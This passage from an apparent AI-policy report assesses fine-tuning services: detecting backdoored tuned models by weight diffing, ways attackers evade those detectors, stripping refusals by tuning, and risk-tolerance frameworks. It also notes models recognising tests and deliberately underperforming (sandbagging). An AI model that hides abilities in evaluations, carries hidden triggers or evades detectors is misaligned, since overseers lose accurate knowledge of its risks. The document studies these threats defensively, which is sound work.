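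### Comparing the model before and after tuning

A provider has both the original weights and the tuned ones, so it can look directly at what the training changed instead of guessing what to ask the model. Researchers call this model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In one version, a trigger makes the model mention whales in its answers.

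Their most successful method subtracts the original weights from the tuned ones, one table of weights at a time, and splits the difference into simple parts:

Δ*W* = Σ *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>

Each *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is a pattern in the model's internal activity that the changed weights respond to, *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is what they add to the activity in response, and *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the strength of the effect. The method takes the few *u*<sub>*i*</sub> with the largest *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> and lists the words it estimates each would make more likely in the model's output. For the whale model, a good list has "whale" near the top. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or see the training data.

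The method put a telltale word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Other methods compare how the tuned and original models behave on ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens of unrelated passages. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses only output probabilities and counts which words the tuned model favours more than the original does. Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the basic backdoors, but much less well when Petrowitsch and colleagues had penalised the model during training for showing traces of the backdoor on ordinary text.

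Comparing weights still worked against that penalty but failed against other tricks, such as rearranging the model's internal units without changing what it computes. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion. A customer of a fine-tuning service can't rearrange the units or add a penalty to the loss, but might imitate some of the penalty's effect by choosing data carefully.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they were signs of the fine-tuning rather than of the backdoor. This is a serious problem on a commercial service, where every model has been fine-tuned. For example, a furniture shop's model will probably produce a list headed by "sofa", and someone still has to decide whether the list is suspicious. The researchers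 scored the methods by looking for a word they had chosen in advance, which a real auditor couldn't do. They don't claim to have built a complete detector.

Some related methods do classify a model as clean or compromised, and the papers on a few of them report perfect results. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each LoRA adapter to 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. The classifier made no mistakes on new adapters for three small open models. *CANARY* (2026) reports perfect separation on four types of model when only 1% of the training data was contaminated. A provider would still need to test both methods on its own large models and against attacks designed to evade detection.

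*Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors a tuned model's traffic using the differences between its weights and the original model's. The method flags a prompt if the model's activity along the directions changed by tuning falls outside the range seen in harmless conversations. It caught every attack on five backdoored models. When it used the tuned weights alone, it missed more than half of the attacks on three of the five, so a provider benefits from having the original model for comparison.

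To detect refusal removal, *Detecting Safety Training Modification* measures how clearly a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless requests. The measure correlated only moderately with how often 14 models complied with harmful requests, and it missed some kinds of tampering. One reason may be that tuning can weaken refusals without removing this separation, as in the *DataShield* results.

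A provider could combine these comparisons with an auditing agent, as Egler and colleagues propose. The agent could use an unexpected word on a list to decide what to ask about. The customer's training data can also narrow the search. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which looks for poisoned tasks by comparing output probabilities, assumes that the auditor starts with a list of possible tasks that includes the poisoned one. A provider could draw up much of that list from the training data.

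### Ten thousand jobs

A small false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when malicious customers are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and the auditing agent performs as well as it did in the study. It catches about 6 of the malicious jobs and misses about 4. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 legitimate jobs. In general, if *m* is the share of jobs that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate,

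share of flags that are correct = *d* × *m* / (*d* × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*))

Here about 5.3% of flags, or one in 19, are correct. If the provider accepted a 5% false positive rate, detection would rise only to 60.1%, and about one flag in 84 would be correct. If it could reduce the false positive rate to 0.1% without losing detections, more than one flag in three would be correct. Reducing false positives would therefore raise the share of correct flags more than catching a few more attacks would.

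Automatically blocking every flagged customer would block about 18 honest customers for each malicious one, so a person would have to review the flags. Reviewing about 106 jobs for two hours each would take one employee a little over five weeks. At $100 an hour, the review would cost about $21,000, or roughly $2 for each of the 10,000 jobs, which is small compared with the average $120 for tuning.

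Getting reviewers to make the right decisions would be harder. Someone who approved every flagged job would be right 18 times out of 19, so reviewers could easily become careless. The agent's reports help because they can include the harmful answers it obtained, which a reviewer can check. But a harmful answer doesn't prove that the customer wanted it. Reviewers may also have to read confidential training data that the customer expected no one to see.

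Reviewing flags also misses the 4 malicious jobs that the agent did not flag. If staff added a random check of 100 unflagged jobs, it would have only about a 4% chance of including any of those 4.

The 56.2% is also an average over eight attacks, and a malicious customer would prefer one that the agent rarely catches. Even with an average attack, a customer who could make three independent attempts before losing the account would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past the agent.

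### What false alarms cost customers

Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's description of its post-tuning evaluation gives a false positive rate. Forum posts show what a wrongly blocked customer might experience, but they are anecdotes. Readers can't inspect the data, and customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post.

In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer complains that OpenAI blocked a model for "harassment" after $500 of training. The customer says the data taught the model a specialised computer language and contained nothing negative. OpenAI had allegedly flagged several of the customer's earlier jobs, but those cost only about $5 each.

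In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a model trained to plan data analysis failed the evaluation, even though an earlier model with the same data, settings and random seed had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released a fix. Sometimes the evaluation itself malfunctions. The job in the "refusals_v3" log finished training in about 47 minutes, then failed because the evaluation hit an internal error and two retries didn't help. Several customers describe similar errors in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*.

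Testing more categories makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless model had an independent 1% chance of failing each of 13 categories, it would have a 12% chance of failing at least one.

Checks on training data lead to similar complaints, as in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, where an academic couldn't train a model to classify political debate. Blocking a finished model costs more, because the customer may already have paid for the training. At an average of $120 each, training the 100 legitimate jobs flagged in the example would cost $12,000. The delay might cost a business more than that. Microsoft doesn't charge for blocked models, which spares honest customers the training cost but also lets malicious customers try again for free.

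The customer who lost $500 asked OpenAI to whitelist the model. A provider that grants such exceptions has to check the model and the customer carefully, because a malicious customer could make the same complaint.

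## Risk tolerance, and what policies and rules say about tuned models

The auditing agent in the last example missed about four malicious jobs out of 10,000. Whether a developer can accept that depends on how much harm those four models could do and on the developer's risk tolerance, which is the level of expected harm above which it says it will not deploy. Any safety case has to show that the risk stays below that level, whether the case relies on the model's inability to cause severe harm, on what attackers can already get elsewhere, or on safeguards.

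### A limit on expected harm

Expected harm is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes:

*R* = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> × *h*<sub>*i*</sub>

An attack that would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year. A developer with a numerical risk tolerance *T* deploys only if *R* is at most *T*.

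The developer also has to say what harm it counts, over what period, and against what baseline. Clymer and colleagues leave the measure of harm open but suggest annual deaths or financial damage. They subtract the risk that would exist if nobody deployed the assistant, so their *T* limits only the harm that deployment adds.

One certain death a year and a one-in-a-million chance each year of a million deaths have the same expected harm. A developer who considers the second much worse could add a separate limit on the probability of very large disasters.

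### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers use capability thresholds instead of a numerical limit. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the developer promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, but the framework gives no number for what is sufficient. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the next threshold, "Critical", because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems.

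Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes setting capability thresholds at which misuse could occur and matching each to a measurable test score.

OpenAI's documents give figures for how bad an outcome must be to count, but these figures don't limit how probable it may be. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

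Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses capability thresholds. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now promises to explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. That makes its risk tolerance harder to state in advance, because the acceptable risk can rise with the expected benefit.

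### What translation loses

Clymer and colleagues start their safety case by converting a developer's qualitative risk levels into numbers. A simple version of the conversion for one kind of attack is

added harm per year = *n* × *a* × Δ*s* × *H*

where *n* is the number of people who seriously attempt the attack each year, *a* is the share who obtain the model's full help, Δ*s* is how much that help raises their chance of success, and *H* is the average harm from a success. Suppose *n* is 20, *a* is 5%, Δ*s* is 0.1 percentage points and *H* is 1,000 deaths. The model then adds one expected death a year.

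A capability test mostly provides evidence about Δ*s*. If a fine-tuning service let more attackers remove the refusals, *a* might rise to 25% and the expected harm to five deaths a year, even though the model would still be on the same side of every capability threshold. A threshold also treats a model just below it the same as one far below it, and nobody can add up threshold judgements from several models to get the total expected harm.

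Thresholds have a practical advantage, because a developer can test a model's capabilities before release but can only guess at *n* and *H*. If both guesses are ten times too low, the true harm could be 100 times the estimate. Shah and colleagues say that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but admit that relating this to overall risk needs more research. An estimate built on such guesses can look more exact than it is, but readers can at least see which guess the conclusion depends on.

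A developer that keeps capability thresholds can still partly account for fine-tuning. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they did. By the same reasoning, the developer should compare the threshold with the highest score a customer could reach by tuning, rather than the stripped model's score.

### One model, one service or everything

A limit also needs a unit. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe incident per year, and its service hosts 5,000 tuned models, each with a chance of one in a million. Every model is 100 times safer than the limit requires. But the expected number of incidents across the service is

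5,000 × 0.000001 = 0.005

The expected number of incidents is 0.005 whether or not the models' risks are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one incident is also about 0.5%, or 50 times the limit. If they are linked, for instance because one attack works on every model, that chance may be lower, but several incidents could happen together.

Averaging makes the problem harder to see. Suppose each of the four malicious models that the auditing agent missed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a severe incident each year. The service can then expect 0.004 severe incidents a year, but the average risk per model, over all 10,000 models, is only four in ten million. If the service attracted 90,000 more honest customers, the average would fall to a tenth of that, and the public would be no safer. A provider could therefore meet a limit on the average risk per model more easily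 by growing.

The developer could instead require each model to stay below the limit. Having more honest customers wouldn't make that limit easier to meet, but it still wouldn't cap the total risk. The developer would also have to show that even the worst model that could pass its checks is safe enough, since it doesn't know which customers are malicious.

A limit on the whole service deals with both problems, but a developer could get around it by offering its models through two services that each stay just within the limit. A limit on everything the developer deploys also prevents this. If that limit is 0.01 expected incidents a year and ordinary chat accounts for 0.007, the fine-tuning services together may add at most 0.003.

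One objection is that a service with 10,000 customers provides more benefit than a service with one, so it should be allowed more risk. Anthropic's weighing of risks against benefits is compatible with this argument. But most customers' benefit comes from ordinary uses such as customer support, which a provider can often support without offering its most dangerous model for tuning. Only the extra value of tuning that model should count in favor of allowing more risk.

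Among these frameworks, Anthropic's comes closest to covering everything. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which must cover all publicly deployed models and give an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy lets the company analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Grouping would be the only practical way to cover thousands of tuned models, but a stripped model doesn't belong in the same group as the original. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for a separate assessment of the remaining risk in each deployment.

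### What developers' frameworks say about fine-tuning

A developer may fine-tune a model in its own tests to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the developer also sells fine-tuning to customers, a rule about those tests doesn't cover the sales.

| Framework | Fine-tuning in the developer's own tests | Fine-tuning by customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Given as an example for models whose weights will be released | Enabling it can require a new review |
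| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says its tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, using a version that almost never refuses. It adds that the methods should depend on the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if the weights will be released. The same principle would require OpenAI to test a closed model by fine-tuning it before offering it through a fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

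The framework does name "enabling finetuning" as a change that may call for a new review, if the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. The demonstrations on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are good evidence that the old safeguards report would not apply to a dangerous model whose safeguards include refusals. OpenAI also lists fine-tuning access among the conditions it could vary between customers, so it could offer tuning only to those it trusts.

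A footnote makes an exception for models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold. These ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. He called this "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he welcomed the update overall.

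The exception is reasonable for a model so far below the threshold that no customer could train it past that point. Closer to the threshold, the exception is safe only if someone notices the increase in capability, and OpenAI's post-tuning evaluation seems mainly to check refusals. If a customer taught a model to find security flaws, the company might have no reason to reassess it. The footnote also refers to models that "we" fine-tune, so it is unclear whether it covers models that customers fine-tune on OpenAI's machines.

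These rules may already be changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Anthropic's policy doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers, but some of its general language could cover it. If a model could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that neither "product surfaces" nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. A fine-tuning service is arguably a product surface. At higher capability levels, the policy also addresses "unauthorized" modification of models, but a customer who pays for a tuning job has permission to modify the model. Anthropic has a separate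 framework for complying with Californian law, so the policy isn't a complete account of its rules.

Google DeepMind implements its approach to misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework. Shah and colleagues say the aim is to stop bad actors from reaching dangerous capabilities through the company's interfaces. One of their methods is to restrict dangerous models to vetted users and uses. Both the aim and the method apply naturally to a fine-tuning service, since it is one of those interfaces.

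### Public rules on modified models

Lawmakers have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says this framework must cover how the developer judges whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to deploy a model.

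The phrase "substantially modified" would be awkward to apply to customers' models. If every tuned model counted, a popular service would need thousands of reports, most of them about harmless changes in style, but if none did, a customer could remove a model's refusals without triggering a report. A report on the whole service would be more useful. It would cover the worst model the service could produce and the checks that model would have to pass.

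In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show they comply with the AI Act. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for safety frameworks that draws mainly on the code's safety chapter. The template includes sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on models that are "similarly safe or safer".

OpenAI applies the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It promises to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". One example it gives is a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, which includes fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals fits this example badly, because the model's capabilities stay the same. It fits the general rule much better, since a developer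 may have accepted the risk because the model refused harmful requests. OpenAI also says it will record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail, and a customer's tuning job is foreseeable.

A customer who fine-tunes a model can become legally responsible as the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this depends mainly on how much computing the fine-tuning uses. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

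Hardly any customer of a fine-tuning service would reach that level. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 100 billion weights, three epochs on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens would take about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If training the original model took 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the job would have to be about 37,000 times larger to reach a third of that. The amount of computing is easy to measure, and the rule spares small businesses from a developer's duties. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, since Qi and colleagues removed a model's refusals with ten examples.

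### When a cloud company hosts the model

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, and researchers have tuned Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon. In these arrangements, the developer trains the original model, tests its capabilities and decides whether to allow tuning. The cloud company deals with the customer and may check the training data and the tuned model, as Microsoft does. The customer chooses the data and writes the prompts.

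The developer may remain legally responsible for the original model while another company runs most of the safeguards. OpenAI says that its American company is responsible for complying with California's law, and that OpenAI Ireland is the legal provider of its most capable models in the European Union. This establishes who is responsible for OpenAI's own models, but not for the versions that Microsoft's customers fine-tune. OpenAI's decision to close its own fine-tuning service doesn't resolve this while Microsoft still sells tuning of the same models.

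The details therefore depend largely on the contract between the two companies. Anthropic's policy makes one officer responsible for reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review would be a natural place to set conditions for fine-tuning.

Clymer and colleagues' safety case suggests what those conditions should be. It depends on knowing how strong the deployed safeguards are and on correcting a growing problem in time. Their illustrative deadline is one month. If a cloud company runs the safeguards, the developer needs to know what they are and when they change. The developer's red team needs permission to submit hostile training jobs to the cloud service, and the cloud company has to agree to suspend a tuned model, or all tuning, within the deadline.

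Without such an agreement, each company may assume that the other is handling a risk. Microsoft's published post-tuning tests have no category for cyber attacks, so a model tuned for hacking might go unchecked if the developer relied on those tests to catch it. Customers can also move between services, so an account ban at one company may achieve little if the other doesn't hear about it. The developer has to count the risk from both services towards its limit, including the one it doesn't run.

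## Arguing that the model would be tolerable with no safeguards at all

If a model couldn't cause severe harm even without safeguards, it matters much less who runs the safeguards or how well they work. Shah and colleagues describe this inability argument as a claim that the system lacks the capability to cause harm. The developer supports the claim with tests of dangerous capabilities and an account of how those capabilities would lead to harm.

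For a fine-tuning service, the argument has four premises:

1. At worst, a customer can obtain a stripped model with further training in something dangerous.
2. The developer's tests came close to that worst case.
3. The model in those tests could not have enabled severe harm.
4. Nothing has happened since to change this.

If all four are true, the developer doesn't need to know how many customers are malicious, how often they try, or how many attempts an auditing agent misses. Even if every attack succeeded, the resulting models would be too weak to matter. The argument also covers every model the service could produce, so nobody has to test thousands of them.

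"Too weak to matter" is a demanding standard, though. Suppose 20 people a year seriously attempt an attack that would kill 1,000, and without safeguards all of them get the model's full help. To add less than one expected death a year, the model must raise each attacker's chance of success by less than

1 / (20 × 1,000) = 0.005 percentage points

No capability test can measure such a small difference, so developers instead judge whether the model gives meaningful help. If they decide it doesn't, they in effect treat the difference as zero.

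### What a customer could build

The first premise leaves out implanted behaviour. A model needs no unusual ability to write security holes into one firm's code, so a model that does this could still pass every test of dangerous capability. The developer can reply that few products could cause harm on the scale that its framework counts as severe. This reply is good for a furniture shop's assistant but weaker for a coding assistant that hundreds of firms rely on. The inability argument therefore works only for harm that depends on what the model can do, and the developer needs a separate argument for harm that depends on people trusting the model.

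A customer can also connect a tuned model to a browser or specialist software, and can often tune it again. The provider of a closed model has an advantage over a developer that publishes its weights, because it knows every training method it sells and can test them all. The provider can also make the worst case milder by restricting the tuning it sells. If it offers only short supervised jobs and never tunes the same model twice, it only has to test what one such job can produce.

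### Whether testers train as well as attackers

A developer's failure to cause harm with its own model doesn't prove that an outsider would fail, because the outsider may put in much more effort, as Shah and colleagues point out. They compensate for this in their safeguard tests by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. Testers who train a model to be dangerous can have similar advantages, including more computing time than a customer is likely to buy and methods that the service doesn't offer. OpenAI took this approach in its worst-case study of gpt-oss.

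The testers can also estimate how much an attacker would gain by spending more on training. Suppose a model needs 70 points on some test to be dangerous. After $10,000 of training it scores 54, after $100,000 it scores 57, and after $1 million it scores 60. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 3 points, so an attacker who spent $10 million might reach 63, which is still below the danger threshold.

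This projection covers more of the same training, but not a better method or better data. Among thousands of customers, some may know a dangerous field better than anyone on the developer's team. The developer should hire outside experts to write training examples, at least in the fields where a mistake would kill the most people.

### Whether the tests would reveal the danger

Google's assessment of one of its recent models shows that this kind of argument depends heavily on judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Finding that a model falls below them is therefore close to making an inability argument.

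In *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that experts tried to get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in two scenarios. The model helped them modestly more than the web did, and some experts obtained accurate, usable information for the whole path to harm in both scenarios. Google concluded that the model had reached the "alert threshold", a warning level below the critical one. It placed the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

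Two scenarios can't cover every route to a weapon, and an attacker might find another where the model is more useful. One solution is to test the steps that many routes share. If every practical route involves troubleshooting failed laboratory work, and the model is bad at that, it matters less which route the attacker picks. Testing shared steps doesn't help against an attacker who can already do the difficult step and needs the model for the rest.

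A model may also perform below its ability in tests. Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash can tell when it is in a test environment, and acknowledges that such environments may not bring out everything a model can do. The weapons chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning is a good remedy, since it recovered most of the hidden ability in Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. A developer that fine-tunes its model as part of the test therefore checks for hidden ability as well as for what a customer could add.

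### How long the conclusion lasts

People may find better ways to use and train a model after it is tested, even if its original weights stay the same. A new software tool might let it complete tasks that it used to fail, or a stronger model might become available to generate training data for it. Kaunismaa and colleagues' open model improved far more when trained on answers from Claude Opus 4 than on answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

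The ability an attacker needs can also change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) how hard it is to set fixed thresholds in computer security when conditions keep changing. Some changes would make the same model less dangerous. Shah and colleagues, for example, want to use AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly.

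A developer can allow for such changes by giving its argument an expiry date. In the example above, the tests reached 60 points and a richer attacker might gain another 3. If new tools and data add about 1 point a month, the model stays below the danger level after *t* months as long as

60 + 3 + 1 × *t* < 70

The developer would have to repeat the tests within seven months. It can only guess at future growth, but it can measure past growth by giving an old model today's tools and training data.

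If the new tests go badly, the developer of a closed model can still withdraw it. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons. If the developer only stopped new tuning jobs, customers could still use the models they had already tuned.

### Why the strongest models no longer qualify

OpenAI's strongest models are far too capable for the company to call them harmless without safeguards, as its "Critical" rating for one of them in September 2026 showed. Less powerful models are now crossing the lower "High" threshold too. GPT-5.5 Instant is the first model in OpenAI's Instant series that the company treats as High both in computer security and in biology and chemistry.

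Such a rating can be a precaution, but a developer that can't rule out the danger can't use the inability argument.

In 2025, a company could still separate its models more clearly by risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard and Claude Sonnet 4 under the less strict Level 2. By August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google sells for less than half the price of Claude Sonnet 5, had reached alert thresholds for both weapons and computer security.

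A developer with several models can apply the inability argument by offering tuning only on those whose most dangerous tuned version would still be unable to cause severe harm. Customers can easily understand this rule, and outsiders can see whether a strong model is on the list of tunable models. However, if cheap models keep improving, the list will increasingly consist of old models, which developers eventually retire.

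### What customers can tune today

The models on offer fit this rule only loosely, and none of the companies has said that it follows one.

| Seller | Model and method | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models, supervised | Active existing customers, until January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Current customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, reinforcement | Customers it invites |
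| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, supervised | Generally available |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, reinforcement | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite, reinforcement | Amazon Bedrock customers |

OpenAI never offered supervised fine-tuning for models newer than the GPT-4.1 series, and it began winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service in May 2026. It planned to remove fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano in October. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were not on its list of planned shutdowns, so fine-tuned versions of them could keep running well into 2027.

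OpenAI hasn't given safety as a reason for the withdrawal. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers in which the company says that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum post, a customer guesses that the company wants to save money. Whatever the reason, the withdrawal will have the same effect on new attacks through this service as a strict safety rule.

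Microsoft has given current customers more time to fine-tune two of its older models, both from 2024, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Amazon launched reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025 with its own Nova 2 Lite, according to AWS.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Claude, but did not name a version. Researchers have publicly attacked one Claude model through Amazon's service, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024.

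Google went in the opposite direction from OpenAI. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, along with continuous tuning, which lets customers train an already tuned model further. The model is much stronger than most of the others in the table. SiliconANGLE reports that on one benchmark it scored 1% ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a fraction of a percent behind Anthropic's Opus 5.

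Google's November announcements for Gemini 4 did not include tuning. This may not be a safety decision either, since Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September and took about two months to make tuning generally available for it.

### How well Gemini 3.8 Flash fits the argument

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its conclusion about severe risks on tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google found no material increase in ability in the relevant areas, and concluded that the newer model was also unlikely to reach any critical level. This is reasonable for two similar models, but applying the conclusion to versions that customers have fine-tuned requires a further inference, and neither model's published summary describes a test of such versions.

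The step matters because Gemini 3.7 Flash had already reached the alert threshold. Google placed it below the critical level partly because experts had to steer it to certain details. A malicious customer with the right expertise might write training examples that teach the model to supply those details without steering, and then share the tuned model with people who lack the expertise. Google could check this by tuning the model on the experts' most successful conversations and repeating the tests with less skilled users.

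Google offers a version specialised for computer security, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, only to approved organisations such as government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. SiliconANGLE reports that it scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. If this score depends on extra training that a customer could imitate, the ordinary model's rating understates what a malicious customer could build from that model. If the training needed data or methods that customers don't have, the rating is a better guide to what they could build.

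Google still applies safeguards against misuse to both Flash models rather than relying on inability alone, so it could defend its fine-tuning service partly by citing those safeguards. The published results don't establish that a fine-tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash would be tolerable without them.

### What withholding access costs

Some customers save a lot of money by fine-tuning. In an early example from OpenAI, the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the length of its prompts by 80%, which helped it go from less than 1 million messages a month to roughly 20 million. To put a price on such a saving, suppose each of 20 million monthly messages needs 2,000 tokens of instructions. At $0.75 per million tokens, Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the instructions would cost $30,000 a month. Cutting them by 80% would save $24,000 a month.

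Fine-tuning can also make a small model good enough to replace a larger one. AWS advertises that reinforcement fine-tuning improves accuracy by 66% on average over the original models. OpenAI's account of falling demand suggests that fine-tuning is less useful than this, and both companies have commercial reasons to present it as they do.

The loss probably falls most heavily on medium-sized customers. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, as saying that a few specialised firms now train models on their own computers more than ever. Most other developers have turned to improving prompts, tools and tests. A company that needs a tuned model but can't run its own training has fewer options, although it can still pay someone to tune an open model. Existing customers may also lose what they have spent. In the forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning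 API and platform*, one customer who had tuned GPT-4.1 mini worried that the money would be wasted once OpenAI retired the model.

A developer can reduce these drawbacks by withholding only its most dangerous models. The furniture shop's assistant doesn't need the best model. A security firm or a biology laboratory might, but a fine-tuned model could also do the most damage in those fields.

Withholding access also makes some safety research harder. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and Egler and colleagues used the same service to build the models for their auditing agent. Open models are only a partial substitute. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment consistently only in very large open models, which are expensive for a university group to train.

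A company can give selected researchers private access, as OpenAI did for Dubiński and colleagues. This preserves some of the research without opening the service to everyone, but it lets the company choose who investigates its models. Researchers given private access without the usual safety filters also can't test whether those filters would stop an attacker. For that, they need access to the service that customers use.

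## Arguing that access adds little to what attackers already have

A developer that can't call its tuned models harmless may still argue that they make little difference. This marginal-risk argument accepts that a malicious customer could build something dangerous, but claims that the same person could build something similar elsewhere. It has three premises:

1. An attacker can download an open model and train it with nobody watching.
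2. The result is about as useful for the harm in question as the best model the service could produce.
3. Attackers whom the service turned away would be able and willing to switch.

If all three are true, closing the service would prevent little harm. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues put extra emphasis on how the model changed existing risks, because OpenAI would have no good way to intervene after publishing the weights. That reason doesn't apply to a fine-tuning service, where the provider can still intervene.

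Attackers can get an open model, and they may not have to train it, because other people have published versions with the refusals removed. Built-in defences against tuning do little to change this. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past two of them without any tuning.

The other premises depend on numbers. Suppose *n* attackers a year would use the service, and a success causes harm *H*. The tuned closed model raises each attacker's chance of success by *s*<sub>closed</sub>, an open model would raise it by *s*<sub>open</sub>, and a share *g* of the attackers could switch. Then

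added harm = *n* × *H* × (*s*<sub>closed</sub> − *g* × *s*<sub>open</sub>)

In an example with 20 attackers a year and 1,000 deaths per successful attack, the closed model raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.10 percentage points, and an open model raises it by 0.09. If every attacker can switch to the open model, the fine-tuning service adds two expected deaths a year. If only half can, it adds 11, because the other half would have no model without the service. Practical obstacles to using an open model can therefore matter more than the difference between the models.

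### How far behind the best open models are

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, on a scale that combines many benchmarks. That month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

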